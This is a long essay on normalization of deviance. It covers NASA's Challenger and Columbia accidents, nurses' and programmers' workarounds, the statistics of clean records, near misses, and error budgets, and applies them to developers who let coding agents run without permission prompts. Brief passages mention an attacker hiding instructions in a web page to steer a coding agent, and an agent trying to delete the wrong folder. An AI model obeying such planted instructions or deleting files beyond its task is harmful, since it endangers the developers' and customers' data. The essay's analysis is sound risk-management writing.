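Photo analysts spotted the strike on 17 January, the second day of the flight. No camera had a clear view of the impact, and one that might have helped was out of focus. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent, so their chairman, Bob Page, asked Shuttle manager Wayne Hale to seek pictures of the wing from the military. By that afternoon, before anyone had analysed the impact, other managers had agreed that it was not a safety problem and could wait until after the holiday weekend.

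Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated that the foam had struck at about 750 feet per second, and used a formula called Crater to predict how deeply it would penetrate a tile. Crater calculates the depth from the debris's size, density and speed and the tile's strength and density, using a constant fitted to test results. Those tests had fired pieces of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles. The foam from Columbia's tank was about 1,200 cubic inches, about 400 times the volume of the largest test piece.

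Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in the small tests and ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Those were reasonable points about small debris, but nobody had tested whether Crater still overestimated the damage from debris 400 times the size. The analyst who ran it had used it only twice before.

For the panels on the front edge of the wing, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. In both analyses, the engineers set aside an alarming result, relying on experience that did not cover the case.

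The engineers studying the strike, called the Debris Assessment Team, knew their analysis was uncertain and wanted images of the shuttle. On 21 January a contractor manager, Bob White, passed on his employees' interest in getting them. The same day, the team asked its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to request them. Rocha wrote to his managers, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The team sent the request through the engineering department because no mission manager was directing its work, and that route made the request look less urgent.

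The next morning, after calls from Hale and another manager, the military began preparing to photograph Columbia. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. The people she asked said they had none, but she never asked the engineers analysing the strike. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers thought Ham had turned down their request, although she was partly responding to the managers' earlier requests.

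### Who had to prove what

A contractor manager told the engineers that NASA would seek pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what that meant, most of the team shrugged. The engineers wanted the pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but they had to show that it was dangerous before they could get them. NASA normally required engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but these engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, as others had on the night before Challenger's launch.

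This reversal was harder to notice in 2003 than in 1986. In 1986, Thiokol's managers openly overruled a recommendation against launching. During Columbia's flight, nobody formally rejected a finding of danger, because the engineers could not produce one without the pictures. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

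On 24 January the team reported that its analysis did not show a threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. So many engineers came to the briefing that some stood in the hallway. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager who had received the briefing, summarized it for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the discussion soon turned to whether the damage was only a turnaround issue, and he agreed that it was. The team's failure to find a danger had by then become a statement that there was none. The official minutes did not mention the strike.

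When asked again on 27 January, engineers at the Johnson Space Center, including Rocha, agreed that the analysis showed no safety issue, although most of the structural engineers there still wanted pictures. Managers were therefore not simply ignoring engineers who had the right answer.

Managers still knew that a big enough piece of foam could destroy the orbiter, but they assumed that this one would do the kind of damage they had seen before. In an e-mail on 21 January, Ham wrote of the case for flying after the October strike: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The next day she asked whether foam was too light ever to cause dangerous damage, and Lambert Austin, a senior manager, replied "NO". Ham focused much of her attention on whether the weak rationale would delay the next launch, for which she was also responsible.

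Ham also thought that nothing could be done for the crew even if pictures revealed serious damage. This belief had little to do with normalization, but it would have made the pictures seem pointless. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to check whether a rescue had been possible, and NASA considered it challenging but feasible. Columbia could have stayed in orbit until 15 February if the crew had conserved supplies, and Atlantis could have been ready to launch on 10 February if NASA had worked around the clock. The rescue would have exposed Atlantis to the same foam risk, and it depended on confirming the damage within the first week and on nearly everything going right.

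### Why the changes after Challenger did not hold

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, created a safety office at headquarters, and made many of the changes to reporting that the Rogers Commission had recommended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that later management decisions had undone the changes to reporting. Under pressure to save money, NASA handed more work to contractors while cutting the staff who supervised them. It therefore depended more on contractors' engineering judgment and was less able to check it.

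At least one reform made after Challenger backfired. NASA had begun to distinguish "in-family" from "out-of-family" problems so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention, but familiar problems then got less, and foam strikes had become very familiar. The contractor did classify Columbia's strike as out-of-family, which should have led NASA to form a "Tiger Team" with a defined role in the mission. Instead the engineers worked outside those procedures as the Debris Assessment Team. The safety office did not correct the mistake. Its head, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, left the decision about pictures to the Shuttle managers.

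The Board compared NASA's experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger departures from the design. It rejected Feynman's comparison of such flights to Russian roulette, because someone playing roulette knows the next shot may be fatal. NASA's reviewers considered one incident at a time, and each decision to fly looked reasonable to them.

Columbia fits Vaughan's strict sense of the term less clearly than Challenger does, because this time insiders broke rules. The Board found that NASA had not followed its own requirements on foam, and Ham's team met five times in 16 days although the rules called for daily meetings. Still, NASA did not hide the foam losses it knew about. Reviewers discussed them and signed the forms, and the requirement for a tank that shed no debris remained in force even though every flight violated it.

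### Vaughan's part in the inquiry

Vaughan testified at a public hearing on 23 April 2003. The news agency UPI reported that she told the Board the problems behind Challenger "have not been fixed". Her curriculum vitae lists her as a consultant, research analyst and member of the writing staff for the inquiry from February to September 2003, and as the author of the chapter comparing the accidents. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) says that she wrote most of that chapter. She was on the Board's staff, so Columbia Magazine overstates her position when it says that the Board asked her to "sit on" it.

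The Board was not an independent judge of Diane Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote its chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger, which applied the theory. But the e-mails and review charts support the theory independently of her, since they show that NASA repeatedly accepted foam loss, whether or not one calls this normalization of deviance. Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, also saw "echoes" of Challenger in the evidence.

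Vaughan later used her own experience to study how a sociological theory reaches policymakers. She concluded that analogy started the process, and that professional standing, personal networks and conversation helped it along. Her account gives a reason for caution, because a striking resemblance between two accidents can draw attention to a theory before anyone has tested how well it explains the second one.

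### The Board's remedies

Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the Board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them to be met before the Shuttle flew again. The Board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years. Its main organizational remedy was an independent technical authority that would control the Shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Managers responsible for launching on time would no longer decide whether a departure from the design was acceptable.

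The Board also recommended making military images of every Shuttle in orbit a standard requirement, so that engineers would not have to prove a "mandatory need" for them. It called for inspection and repair in orbit, training for emergencies in which information is incomplete, and a launch schedule that matched NASA's resources.

Discovery's tank shed another large piece of foam in July 2005, in the first test of NASA's response to the accident. The foam missed the orbiter, but NASA stopped flying for almost a year to change the tank, whereas in October 2002 it had kept flying after foam hit a booster. NASA also created a technical authority, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the new inspections and the changes to the tank.

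The Shuttle flew 22 more times after the Columbia accident without losing another crew, and NASA retired it in 2011. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the remedies worked. At the earlier rate of two Shuttles lost in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more without an accident.

### What a second accident adds

Challenger alone could have resulted from one group of people and one badly understood joint. By 2003 many of the managers were new, the damaged part was different, and NASA had rewritten its procedures because of the first accident. The pattern came back anyway, which supports Vaughan's view that replacing people would not be enough. The two accidents do not show how common the pattern is elsewhere, because both happened at the same agency, with the same type of vehicle and similar budget and schedule pressure.

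Knowing about the danger did not prevent the accident either. Everyone at NASA knew about Challenger, and Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years, although there is no evidence that Columbia's managers had read it. NASA had also put up posters urging employees to speak up if something was unsafe, and Rocha quoted one in the e-mail he never sent.

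## Hospitals and software teams before coding agents

After Vaughan published her book in 1996, researchers applied her term to oil rigs, railways, fire crews and, most often, hospitals. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed this work in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. In February 2021 they searched four academic databases for the term and the related phrase "risk normalization", and found 147 papers. They discarded papers about biology, papers on industries without obvious physical dangers, papers they could not obtain, and four that discussed only the Shuttle. Of the 33 that remained, 14 were about healthcare and nine about energy and processing industries such as oil and chemicals. The other ten included studies of rail, aviation and firefighting, but none of the 33 was about software.

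### A concept with little data behind it

The same explanations recur across the 33 papers. Staff cut corners because managers want more output, or because a procedure is clumsy or out of date. Their leaders cut corners too, or ignore it when staff do. When nothing bad happens, the shortcut becomes routine and people stop noticing the danger, which the reviewers call risk normalization. In one of the few papers based on direct observation, Naweed, Rainbird and Dance reported that train drivers under pressure to run on time had come to interpret signals in a way that let trains go faster. On some journeys they drove under caution signals the whole way, so the signals had lost much of their value as warnings.

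This agreement is weaker support for the concept than it looks. The reviewers found the papers by searching for the concept's name, and its definition includes the absence of bad consequences, so the papers could be expected to mention that absence. Most of the papers also contain no new data. By the reviewers' count, 21 relied on secondary sources and 13 did not, which would make 34 papers. Seven of the 13 were case studies. Only one person coded the texts. The reviewers did not grade the papers' quality because the usual grading tools do not work for conceptual articles and case studies. They call their model preliminary and untested.

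Much of the existing data comes from cases that ended badly. ASHRM's *Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare* (2021), a tip sheet from an American association of hospital risk managers, cites an analysis of 245 closed malpractice claims. The analysts found a poor safety culture and violations of the standard of care across the claims. But Perrow's objection to accident investigations applies here too, because the claims leave out patients who got the same careless treatment and weren't harmed.

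The meaning of the term also changed as its use spread beyond NASA. Sedlar and colleagues define it as a gradual loss of sensitivity to risk in "individuals or groups" who keep departing from standard procedures, whereas the booster engineers had followed theirs. The reviewers identified this loss of sensitivity in only three of the 14 healthcare papers, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and processing. They identified production pressure in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. The reviewers suggest that hospital staff may keep quiet about growing used to danger because medicine tends to blame individuals. Perhaps many hospital papers also use the term for rule-breaking by overworked staff who still know the risk.

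### The second password

John Banja, a medical ethicist at Emory University, collected examples of such rule-breaking. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) includes a story an experienced nurse told him about a unit for newborn babies.

The unit kept its drugs in a computerized cart. To give a baby a drug, a nurse entered her password, took out a vial, drew up the dose and gave it. Newborns need small doses, so the vial often had some of the drug left in it, which somebody could steal. The rule therefore required the nurse to call a colleague, who would watch her throw the remainder away and then enter her own password to confirm it. Instead, the nurses shared their passwords and each entered both herself, so the computer recorded a witness who had not been there.

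The nurses were extremely busy and disliked interrupting one another. They also resented the rule, because it implied that they might be thieves. Banja thinks it is easy for people who would never steal drugs to come to see a rule against stealing as one that doesn't concern them.

Other staff say they break rules for the patient's sake. A phlebotomist tore one fingertip off her required gloves before drawing blood, because she had trouble feeling a baby's vein through latex and did not want to stick the child repeatedly. Her supervisor had to confront her three times before she stopped. New nurses may not know that their colleagues are teaching them shortcuts, and those who do know often keep quiet. Banja cites a survey of more than 1,700 health workers, who found confronting a colleague "between difficult and impossible". Supervisors may not report a violation either, since reporting it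 would make their own unit look bad.

Most of these people know the rule they are breaking. Banja calls the violations "frequently intentional" and says that a whole unit often takes part. This fits the popular sense of "normalization of deviance" better than Vaughan's. His theory of how shortcuts spread comes largely from research on corruption in business. In his account, newcomers who see respected colleagues break a rule win acceptance by breaking it too, and they learn the justifications. He cites later articles by Vaughan, but not her book on Challenger.

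In the worst case in Banja's paper, an anaesthesiologist switched off a patient's ventilator during an operation so that the surgeon could take an X-ray. It should have stayed off for only a few seconds, but he did not restart it. Someone had set the alarms to stay silent indefinitely, so none alerted him, and the patient died 11 days later. Banja, an expert witness in the case, suggests that the staff may have found the beeping annoying. He does not say how long the alarms had been silenced or what the staff thought about it, so the case is better evidence that silencing alarms is dangerous than that anyone had gradually come to accept it.

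Banja also acknowledges that some rules are bad. If most staff ignore a rule, he wants the hospital to consider whether it needs that rule.

### Watching nurses at work

Researchers can avoid the bias of malpractice claims by observing people before anything goes wrong. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) sent trained observers on medication rounds in four Dutch hospitals. The rules required nurses to scan the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. The nurses knew they were being watched, but not exactly what the observer was recording. In 62.7 percent of 5,793 administrations, the observers saw at least one workaround, such as skipping the scan. The nurse was not always to blame, since some patients had no barcoded wristband.

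On shifts with at least six patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were more than five times as high as on shifts with five or fewer. But nurses with more than two years' experience were not significantly more or less likely to use workarounds than newer ones. If individual nurses gradually became less cautious over years of using workarounds without incident, the experienced nurses should have used them more. The result fits better with work pressure, or with newcomers quickly copying the rest of the ward, as Banja's account would predict. The workarounds were probably not harmless, because the same team had earlier found more medication errors where nurses used them.

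Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, asked how nurses feel about such shortcuts. The researchers observed 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals and interviewed nurses about the electronic system they used for giving drugs. Some nurses marked late drugs as "delayed" to clear the overdue alert. Nurses who moved between wards adopted each ward's habits. Some believed that managers knowingly ignored violations but would blame the nurse if a patient came to harm. Many lowered their voices when the subject came up, and one described herself and her colleagues as "naughty".

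These nurses took the shortcuts routinely but still felt uneasy, so they had not fully come to see them as acceptable. Some of the shortcuts were also sensible. When a patient had a drug-resistant infection, nurses left the computer trolley outside the room to avoid spreading the bacteria, although this made it easier to mix up drugs. This broke a rule, but that alone does not make it a decline in standards.

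### Luu's software companies

Dan Luu, a programmer, read Banja's paper and recognized his own industry in it. He wrote that he had never seen anyone use the term about software. His essay *Normalization of deviance* (2015) is a collection of anecdotes, mostly about anonymous companies, and contains almost no measurements. The anecdotes illustrate what the idea could mean in a software team, but they cannot show how common the problem is.

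At one company, the build broke several times a day. A build turns programmers' code into a working program, and while it is broken nobody can rely on the shared code. Luu tried and failed to persuade his colleagues to run a build before adding their changes. Someone told him that the breakages were fine because they affected everyone equally.

Another of Luu's stories is about automated tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Many well-known start-ups around San Francisco used a tool that reruns such a test and reports a pass if any attempt succeeds. Luu asked programmers from three companies what they thought the tool did, and they all guessed that it reports a failure if any attempt fails, a much stricter check. This is the closest of his anecdotes to the O-rings, because a failing test is an anomaly and these companies treated it as normal.

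The second-worst outage Luu can think of resembles the case of the torn glove. A database service had become slow, and someone wrote a fix. The rule was to install changes gradually, so that a mistake would affect only some machines. To spare customers the slowness, the person installed the fix on every machine at once. The fix exposed a hidden bug, and the service failed worldwide.

Newcomers notice such habits because they can still compare them with what they saw elsewhere. Luu relays an account by another programmer, Julia Evans, of how this wears off. A new employee is appalled, and longtime employees say they know about the problem and are concerned. The new employee gets used to it and gives the same answer when the next recruit is appalled. Luu adds that newcomers rarely know whom to tell or how to change anything, and by the time they find out, they are no longer shocked.

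Hospital staff also describe getting used to lax practices. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study, describes a clinician who found his new hospital oddly relaxed about blood transfusion requests. He said that after a while, people accept that this is how the place works.

Newcomers can recognize a bad practice only if they have seen a better one. A graduate in a first job may mistake the shortcut for the proper method. When Luu wrote that a build could pass nearly every time with fairly little effort, the most common reply was that he must work with superstars, because everyone breaks the build a few times a week.

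Luu recommends changing what companies reward. In his experience, telling programmers to follow a better practice helps a bit, and enforcing it in code review helps a lot. But if a company promotes people for launching features and for heroic repairs, its programmers will neglect the dull work that prevents failures. One large company came close to rewarding maintenance fairly after leaders reviewed surveys and spot-checked decisions about pay and promotion. Another relied on announcements, sometimes with a video and a quiz, and its engineers mostly talked about how out of touch management was. Luu has no general method for telling which of the newcomers' complaints matter.

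He also thinks young companies are right to neglect precautions at first, because they have almost nothing to lose. Some of his companies may therefore never have had a higher standard to drift from. They kept their start-up habits after growing to be worth more than a billion dollars, and people who came from Google judged them by Google's standard.

### Smaller groups and no waivers

Vaughan used normalization of deviance to explain a decision that involved a space agency, its contractor and several levels of review. Some healthcare writers have narrowed the concept to small groups or individuals. Banja wrote about the nurses or technicians on a single unit, and sometimes about one person. In *Normalization of deviance a constant risk* (2008), a newsletter article based on his views, a person skips a step, finds it easier to skip the next time, and soon no longer thinks of it as a shortcut.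 AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, applies the term to "individuals, teams or organizations". *Adverse Moral Selection* explains the process by moral disengagement, in which ordinarily conscientious people suppress their disapproval of their own actions. But *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* still applies the concept to organizations whose staff report near misses and short staffing until everyone treats them as normal.

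Applying the term to one person makes it easier to use but discards much of Vaughan's explanation, which involves structural secrecy and shared belief. The first requires a division of labour and the second requires a group. "Complacency" already describes one person growing careless after a run of luck, and the sociological term adds little to it.

These cases also lacked a formal review of each exception. The nurses asked nobody's permission to share their passwords, and Luu mentions no approval for installing the database fix everywhere at once. Such habits leave no series of signed decisions, and the records may even make it look as if everyone complied, as the drug cart's did. The Columbia inquiry's main remedy, an independent authority over waivers, would do little for hospitals and software teams, because nobody applies for a waiver before sharing a password or switching a coding agent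 to automatic approval.

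## How normalized deviance differs from accepting a risk

Paperwork is not enough to tell an accepted risk from a normalized one. People who decide to take a risk can produce a signed document that says so, but so can some people who drifted into one. NASA's managers reviewed and signed for the damaged seals and the falling foam, flight after flight. The nurses who shared their passwords had no such document, because they never noticed making a decision.

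The signatures may even have contributed to the drift. Every responsible party had to sign before a Shuttle flew, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded that this arrangement "in effect renders no one accountable". In 1986, a U.S. House committee had found that the readiness reviews worked exactly as NASA designed them, but that nobody could expect them to stop a flight over a flaw that project managers had already declared acceptable.

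Accepting a risk differs from normalizing deviance in the reasons people have for going ahead. Documents are good evidence of what people believed, but a written sign-off doesn't settle which of the two happened. NASA's managers signed off on the foam loss without understanding why the foam came off. A programmer who switches off permission prompts for an afternoon, on a spare laptop with nothing on it, may have thought carefully about what could go wrong without writing any of it down.

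### Five questions

Vaughan's account of Challenger and the Board's findings on Columbia suggest five questions that distinguish normalized deviance from an accepted risk better than looking for signatures does, although neither source presents them as a list.

1. Do people compare today's practice with the original standard, or with the last exception?
2. Do they accept the departure because they understand what causes the failure, or only because no harm has followed?
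3. Have they said what evidence would make them reverse the decision, and has such evidence ever made them do so?
4. Do the people deciding still know that the practice is an exception, and why the rule existed?
5. Do the people who would bear the loss know about the risk, and have they agreed to it?

NASA's certification of the Shuttle's main engines shows how changes that each look modest can move a baseline far from the original rule. The engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman examined them to find out whether the trouble went beyond the boosters. NASA had started with a strict rule that two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice as long as the time it wanted to certify. American aviation regulators count a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Cracks appeared in the Shuttle's blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full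 power. NASA then set the limit for those blades at the same 1,375 seconds, dropping the factor of two. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

NASA's "in-family" label made such steps easy because it could apply to damage outside the permitted limits once the program had approved similar damage. Engineers who checked whether new damage was in-family were therefore comparing it with earlier exceptions.

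CAIB wrote of the seals and the foam in the two accidents that "engineers understood what was happening, but they never understood why". NASA suspected that gas trapped under the foam was blowing it off, so engineers poked small holes to let the gas out. In 2003 NASA was still studying whether trapped gas was the cause, and experiments for the Board suggested others. Nobody could explain why, of the two bipod ramps, only the left had ever lost foam.

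Feynman showed that the calculation of how deeply gas could burn an O-ring reflected less understanding than it appeared to. It used a formula in which erosion rose with heat to the power of 0.58, because that curve best fitted data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the curve's value and others were half. A formula like this summarizes damage engineers have already seen, so it gives little warning of what will happen under new conditions.

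People sensibly rely on some things without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. But their only evidence is then the record of past results, which needs to be long and to cover the conditions that matter.

When NASA found cracked metal balls in a strut assembly and faults in the wiring, it stopped launching, sometimes for months, because engineers could see how those problems might destroy a Shuttle. Foam never led to the same response. In March 1992, for example, Atlantis flew even though the foam anomaly from January's flight was still open. NASA also had a procedure for analysing hazards when it designed or changed a part, but none for revising the analysis when the part didn't work as expected.

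A reversal condition is easy to state, so it matters whether anyone has ever acted on one. Mulloy's launch constraint before Challenger was a reversal condition on paper, but he waived it for every flight.

People can also remember a rule while forgetting its purpose. Feynman considered the checking of the Shuttle's flight software to be of the highest quality. A separate group tested each release as though it were a customer looking for faults, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. The group had found only about six such errors. Managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests, which seemed to them unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. Feynman objected that they did not appreciate how a small change in one part of a program can cause an error in another, which was the reason for testing everything again.

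Managers forgot the risk more completely with foam. Even after Columbia broke up, the Shuttle program manager discounted foam as a probable cause in press briefings, saying that managers were "comfortable" with their earlier assessments.

Consent also belongs on the list, because nobody can accept a risk on behalf of people who don't know about it. It is a separate matter from normalization, since a group can normalize a danger that threatens only itself. Feynman thought that astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks. In his view, the most serious effect of NASA's exaggerated confidence was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly in the Shuttle as if it were an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among those killed on Challenger. A developer who turns off the prompts on her own machine risks only her own property, but doing the same on a machine that holds customers'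 addresses also puts those customers at risk.

The answers will sometimes differ. A team may understand a failure well but never have told its customers about it, or it may follow a rule faithfully without knowing what the rule is for.

### What a clean record proves

Most people who relax a safeguard point to a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. One can calculate how much such a run proves, provided that the trials are alike.

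Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of failing, and that one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which so clean a run would happen only one time in twenty. They set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, and it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples larger than 30, as a reminder that a complication they have never seen could still occur.

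| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | A first afternoon with a coding agent |
| 24 | 12% | Shuttle flights before Challenger |
| 100 | 3% | Hospital patients without heart monitors |
| 500 | 0.6% | Several months of agent sessions |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | A large company's agent sessions |

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that is short of monitored beds and moves low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack to ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, none has come to harm. The risk is probably low, but the hospital can't yet exclude a rate of harm of 3 in 100.

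For the developer with 500 clean sessions, the bound of 0.6 percent is about 1 in 167. If the true rate were that high, she would have a 95 percent chance of at least one failure in her next 500 sessions. That rate is the pessimistic end of the range, not a forecast. A different calculation treats every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely before the first session. After 500 clean sessions, it gives a 501 in 1,001 chance, or about even, that the next 500 will also be clean. That starting assumption is pessimistic for a commercial product that many other people already use, so her real odds may be better.

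Other people's clean records are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because those who had an accident may have stopped recommending the practice. If 1,000 developers each ran 500 sessions, and 0.6 percent of sessions failed, about 50 developers would never see a failure and could truthfully report that nothing had gone wrong.

The bound for the Shuttle has a different flaw. It counts the 24 flights before Challenger as clean because they all landed, although many came back with burned seals. Feynman pointed out that if failure is fairly likely, a reasonable number of flights will show troubles and near failures. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, also looked at similar machines and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology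 of the time. A developer can use the same method by reading about accidents other people have had with similar tools.

For coding agents, the assumption that trials are alike is a bigger problem than the formula. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page chooses the conditions of the trial, so 500 sessions without such an attack give no upper bound on how often one would succeed. The attacker can also reuse a successful instruction against thousands of other developers.

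Vendors replace the models inside their products, sometimes every few months. An old model's record is evidence about its successor, since the two may share much of their training, but nobody knows how much weight to give it. Tasks change too, often because earlier ones went well. A developer who has watched an agent tidy test files without incident may then let it reorganize a live database, so her confidence comes from a different kind of work than the one that now exposes her to risk. Some of the sessions she counts as clean may also contain undiscovered flaws.

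A record without failures is evidence of safety, as long as the work stays the same. After ten clean sessions, a failure rate of one in four is still plausible, but 500 rule it out for practical purposes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling it "a logically invalid inference" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The developer is right to trust the agent more than she did on the first afternoon. Her record justifies confidence about ordinary work at roughly the level in the table, and whether that is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. A rate of 1 in 167 is excellent if a failure wastes 20 minutes, but far too high if it destroys the only copy of a company's orders.

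### Near misses

A near miss often reassures people, though it should worry them more than an uneventful day because it reveals a way for the disaster to happen. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. The manager who avoided failure by luck got ratings similar to those of the successful manager, and both were rated significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

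In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave every participant the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph describing near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. The researchers found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. It would have been defensible to infer that the equipment was tougher than the data suggested, but people can apparently state a risk correctly while acting as if it were smaller. The same may be true of developers who accurately describe the dangers of automatic approval and leave it switched on.

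The same event can also make people more careful if they see it differently. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that had not occurred underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened took more precautions. If an agent tries to delete the wrong folder and fails only because it lacks permission, a log of completed tasks will show a small error followed by a success, so somebody has to decide to call it a near miss.

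Participants in experiments like these have little to lose, so evidence from real organizations is useful. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. When NASA's leaders emphasized safety and the significance of a project, the organization was more likely to recognize near misses and less likely to treat them as successes. The study covers one agency, and leaders who emphasize safety may also do other things that help people recognize near misses.

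### Error budgets

Teams that practice site reliability engineering, which uses software methods to keep large online services running, state in advance how much risk they will tolerate. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on the subject, begins by rejecting the aim of a service that never fails. Each improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the last, and users may not notice it because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does.

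Google's product managers therefore set a target called a service level objective. The failures the target allows are called the error budget. If a service must answer 99.999 percent of its queries correctly in a quarter, it may fail on 0.001 percent. A fault that makes it fail on 0.0002 percent uses a fifth of that budget. Developers can release new features as long as some of the budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop while they make the service more reliable.

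The team sets the limit before it knows how the quarter will go, so a bad month doesn't become the new normal. A monitoring system counts the failures, so people eager to launch don't control the count. The limit also balances costs and benefits. In the chapter's example, a service earns $1 million, and raising its reliability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would bring in another $900. If the improvement costs more than that, Google should leave the service as it is. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google deliberately gave it a lower reliability target than its business products because the site was still changing fast.

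*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a sample policy for a fictional game service. It names its author and approver and sets a date within a year to review it. If the service exceeds its error budget over four weeks, the team halts everything except the most urgent repairs and security fixes. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a written investigation, and disputes go to the chief technology officer.

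Halting launches causes problems of its own, which tempts teams to avoid it. Google (2018) warns that developers who keep working during a freeze build up a backlog of changes. When the freeze ends, those changes reach users all at once and the service breaks more often. The arrangement depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch anyway. Teams can also loosen the target if they are having trouble releasing features, which Google presents as an advantage. It can be one, but a team that loosens the target every time it gets in the way is drifting in the same way, through a more formal process.

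Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, small and easy to count. *Embracing Risk* compares a fault that stops profile pictures from appearing in an address book with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The first can count against an error budget, but the second may justify shutting down the whole service. Similarly, a team could budget for the number of times a coding agent breaks the build, but it would do better to keep the agent away from the customer database than to budget for thefts of it.

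### An exception for a coding agent

The developers at the online shop with the wrong delivery dates want to run their agent without permission prompts. They could handle automatic approval in a similar way. An invented exception might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standing rule | A person approves every command that a coding agent runs, because one wrong command can destroy files or send secrets to a stranger. |
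| Exception | The agent may run commands without permission prompts. |
| Scope | Repairs to the order-confirmation code, inside a sandbox with invented customer data. The sandbox holds no passwords, has no connection to the live shop and cannot reach the open internet. Code review stays as it is. |
| Benefit | Developers save about 40 minutes a day. |
| Owner | Hanna Brandt, who leads the ordering team. |
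| Approver | The head of security, who is not responsible for the team's deadlines. |
| Expiry date | 31 January 2027. The prompts return automatically. |
| Reversal condition | The prompts return the same day if the agent reaches or tries to reach anything outside the sandbox, or if the vendor changes the model. |
| Who bears a loss | The team, which could lose a day's work and has agreed to that. Customers have no data in the sandbox. |
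| Renewal | The approver compares the request with the standing rule, and does not treat this exception as a precedent. |

Because the exception has an expiry date, the prompts come back on even if everyone forgets about them. Without one, a developer who turned them off and forgot would leave them off indefinitely. The reversal condition includes the word "tries" so that a near miss triggers it, even if the sandbox held. A change of model also ends the exception, because the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

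A form like this can become routine. If the head of security renews it every quarter without reading it, the company will be repeating on a small scale what happened in NASA's readiness reviews. A developer working alone has nobody independent to ask, and ten entries would be too much for an afternoon's experiment. She could still write down what she is risking and when she will turn the prompts back on.

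### Related ideas

Several other terms describe people or organizations becoming less careful, and writers sometimes use them interchangeably with Vaughan's.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how workers look for cheaper and easier ways to do a job, and so move towards the boundary beyond which accidents happen. His model explains the pressure on them to move, but they can do so without changing their minds about what is acceptable.

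Scott Snook studied the 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. He used the term "practical drift" to describe how local routines slowly move away from written procedure. This drift becomes dangerous when groups whose routines have diverged suddenly have to work together.

Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" is a broader concept than normalization of deviance. As Barkett and colleagues summarize it, an organization under competitive pressure moves towards the edge of safe operation through small adaptations, each of which makes the next easier to justify.

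Automation bias is a person's tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect someone on their first day with a new tool, whereas normalization of deviance develops over time, as people repeatedly deviate from a standard without serious harm.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. After two hundred permission prompts, a developer may stop reading them but still believe that she should, so her standard has not changed.

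### Hindsight, missing standards and learning

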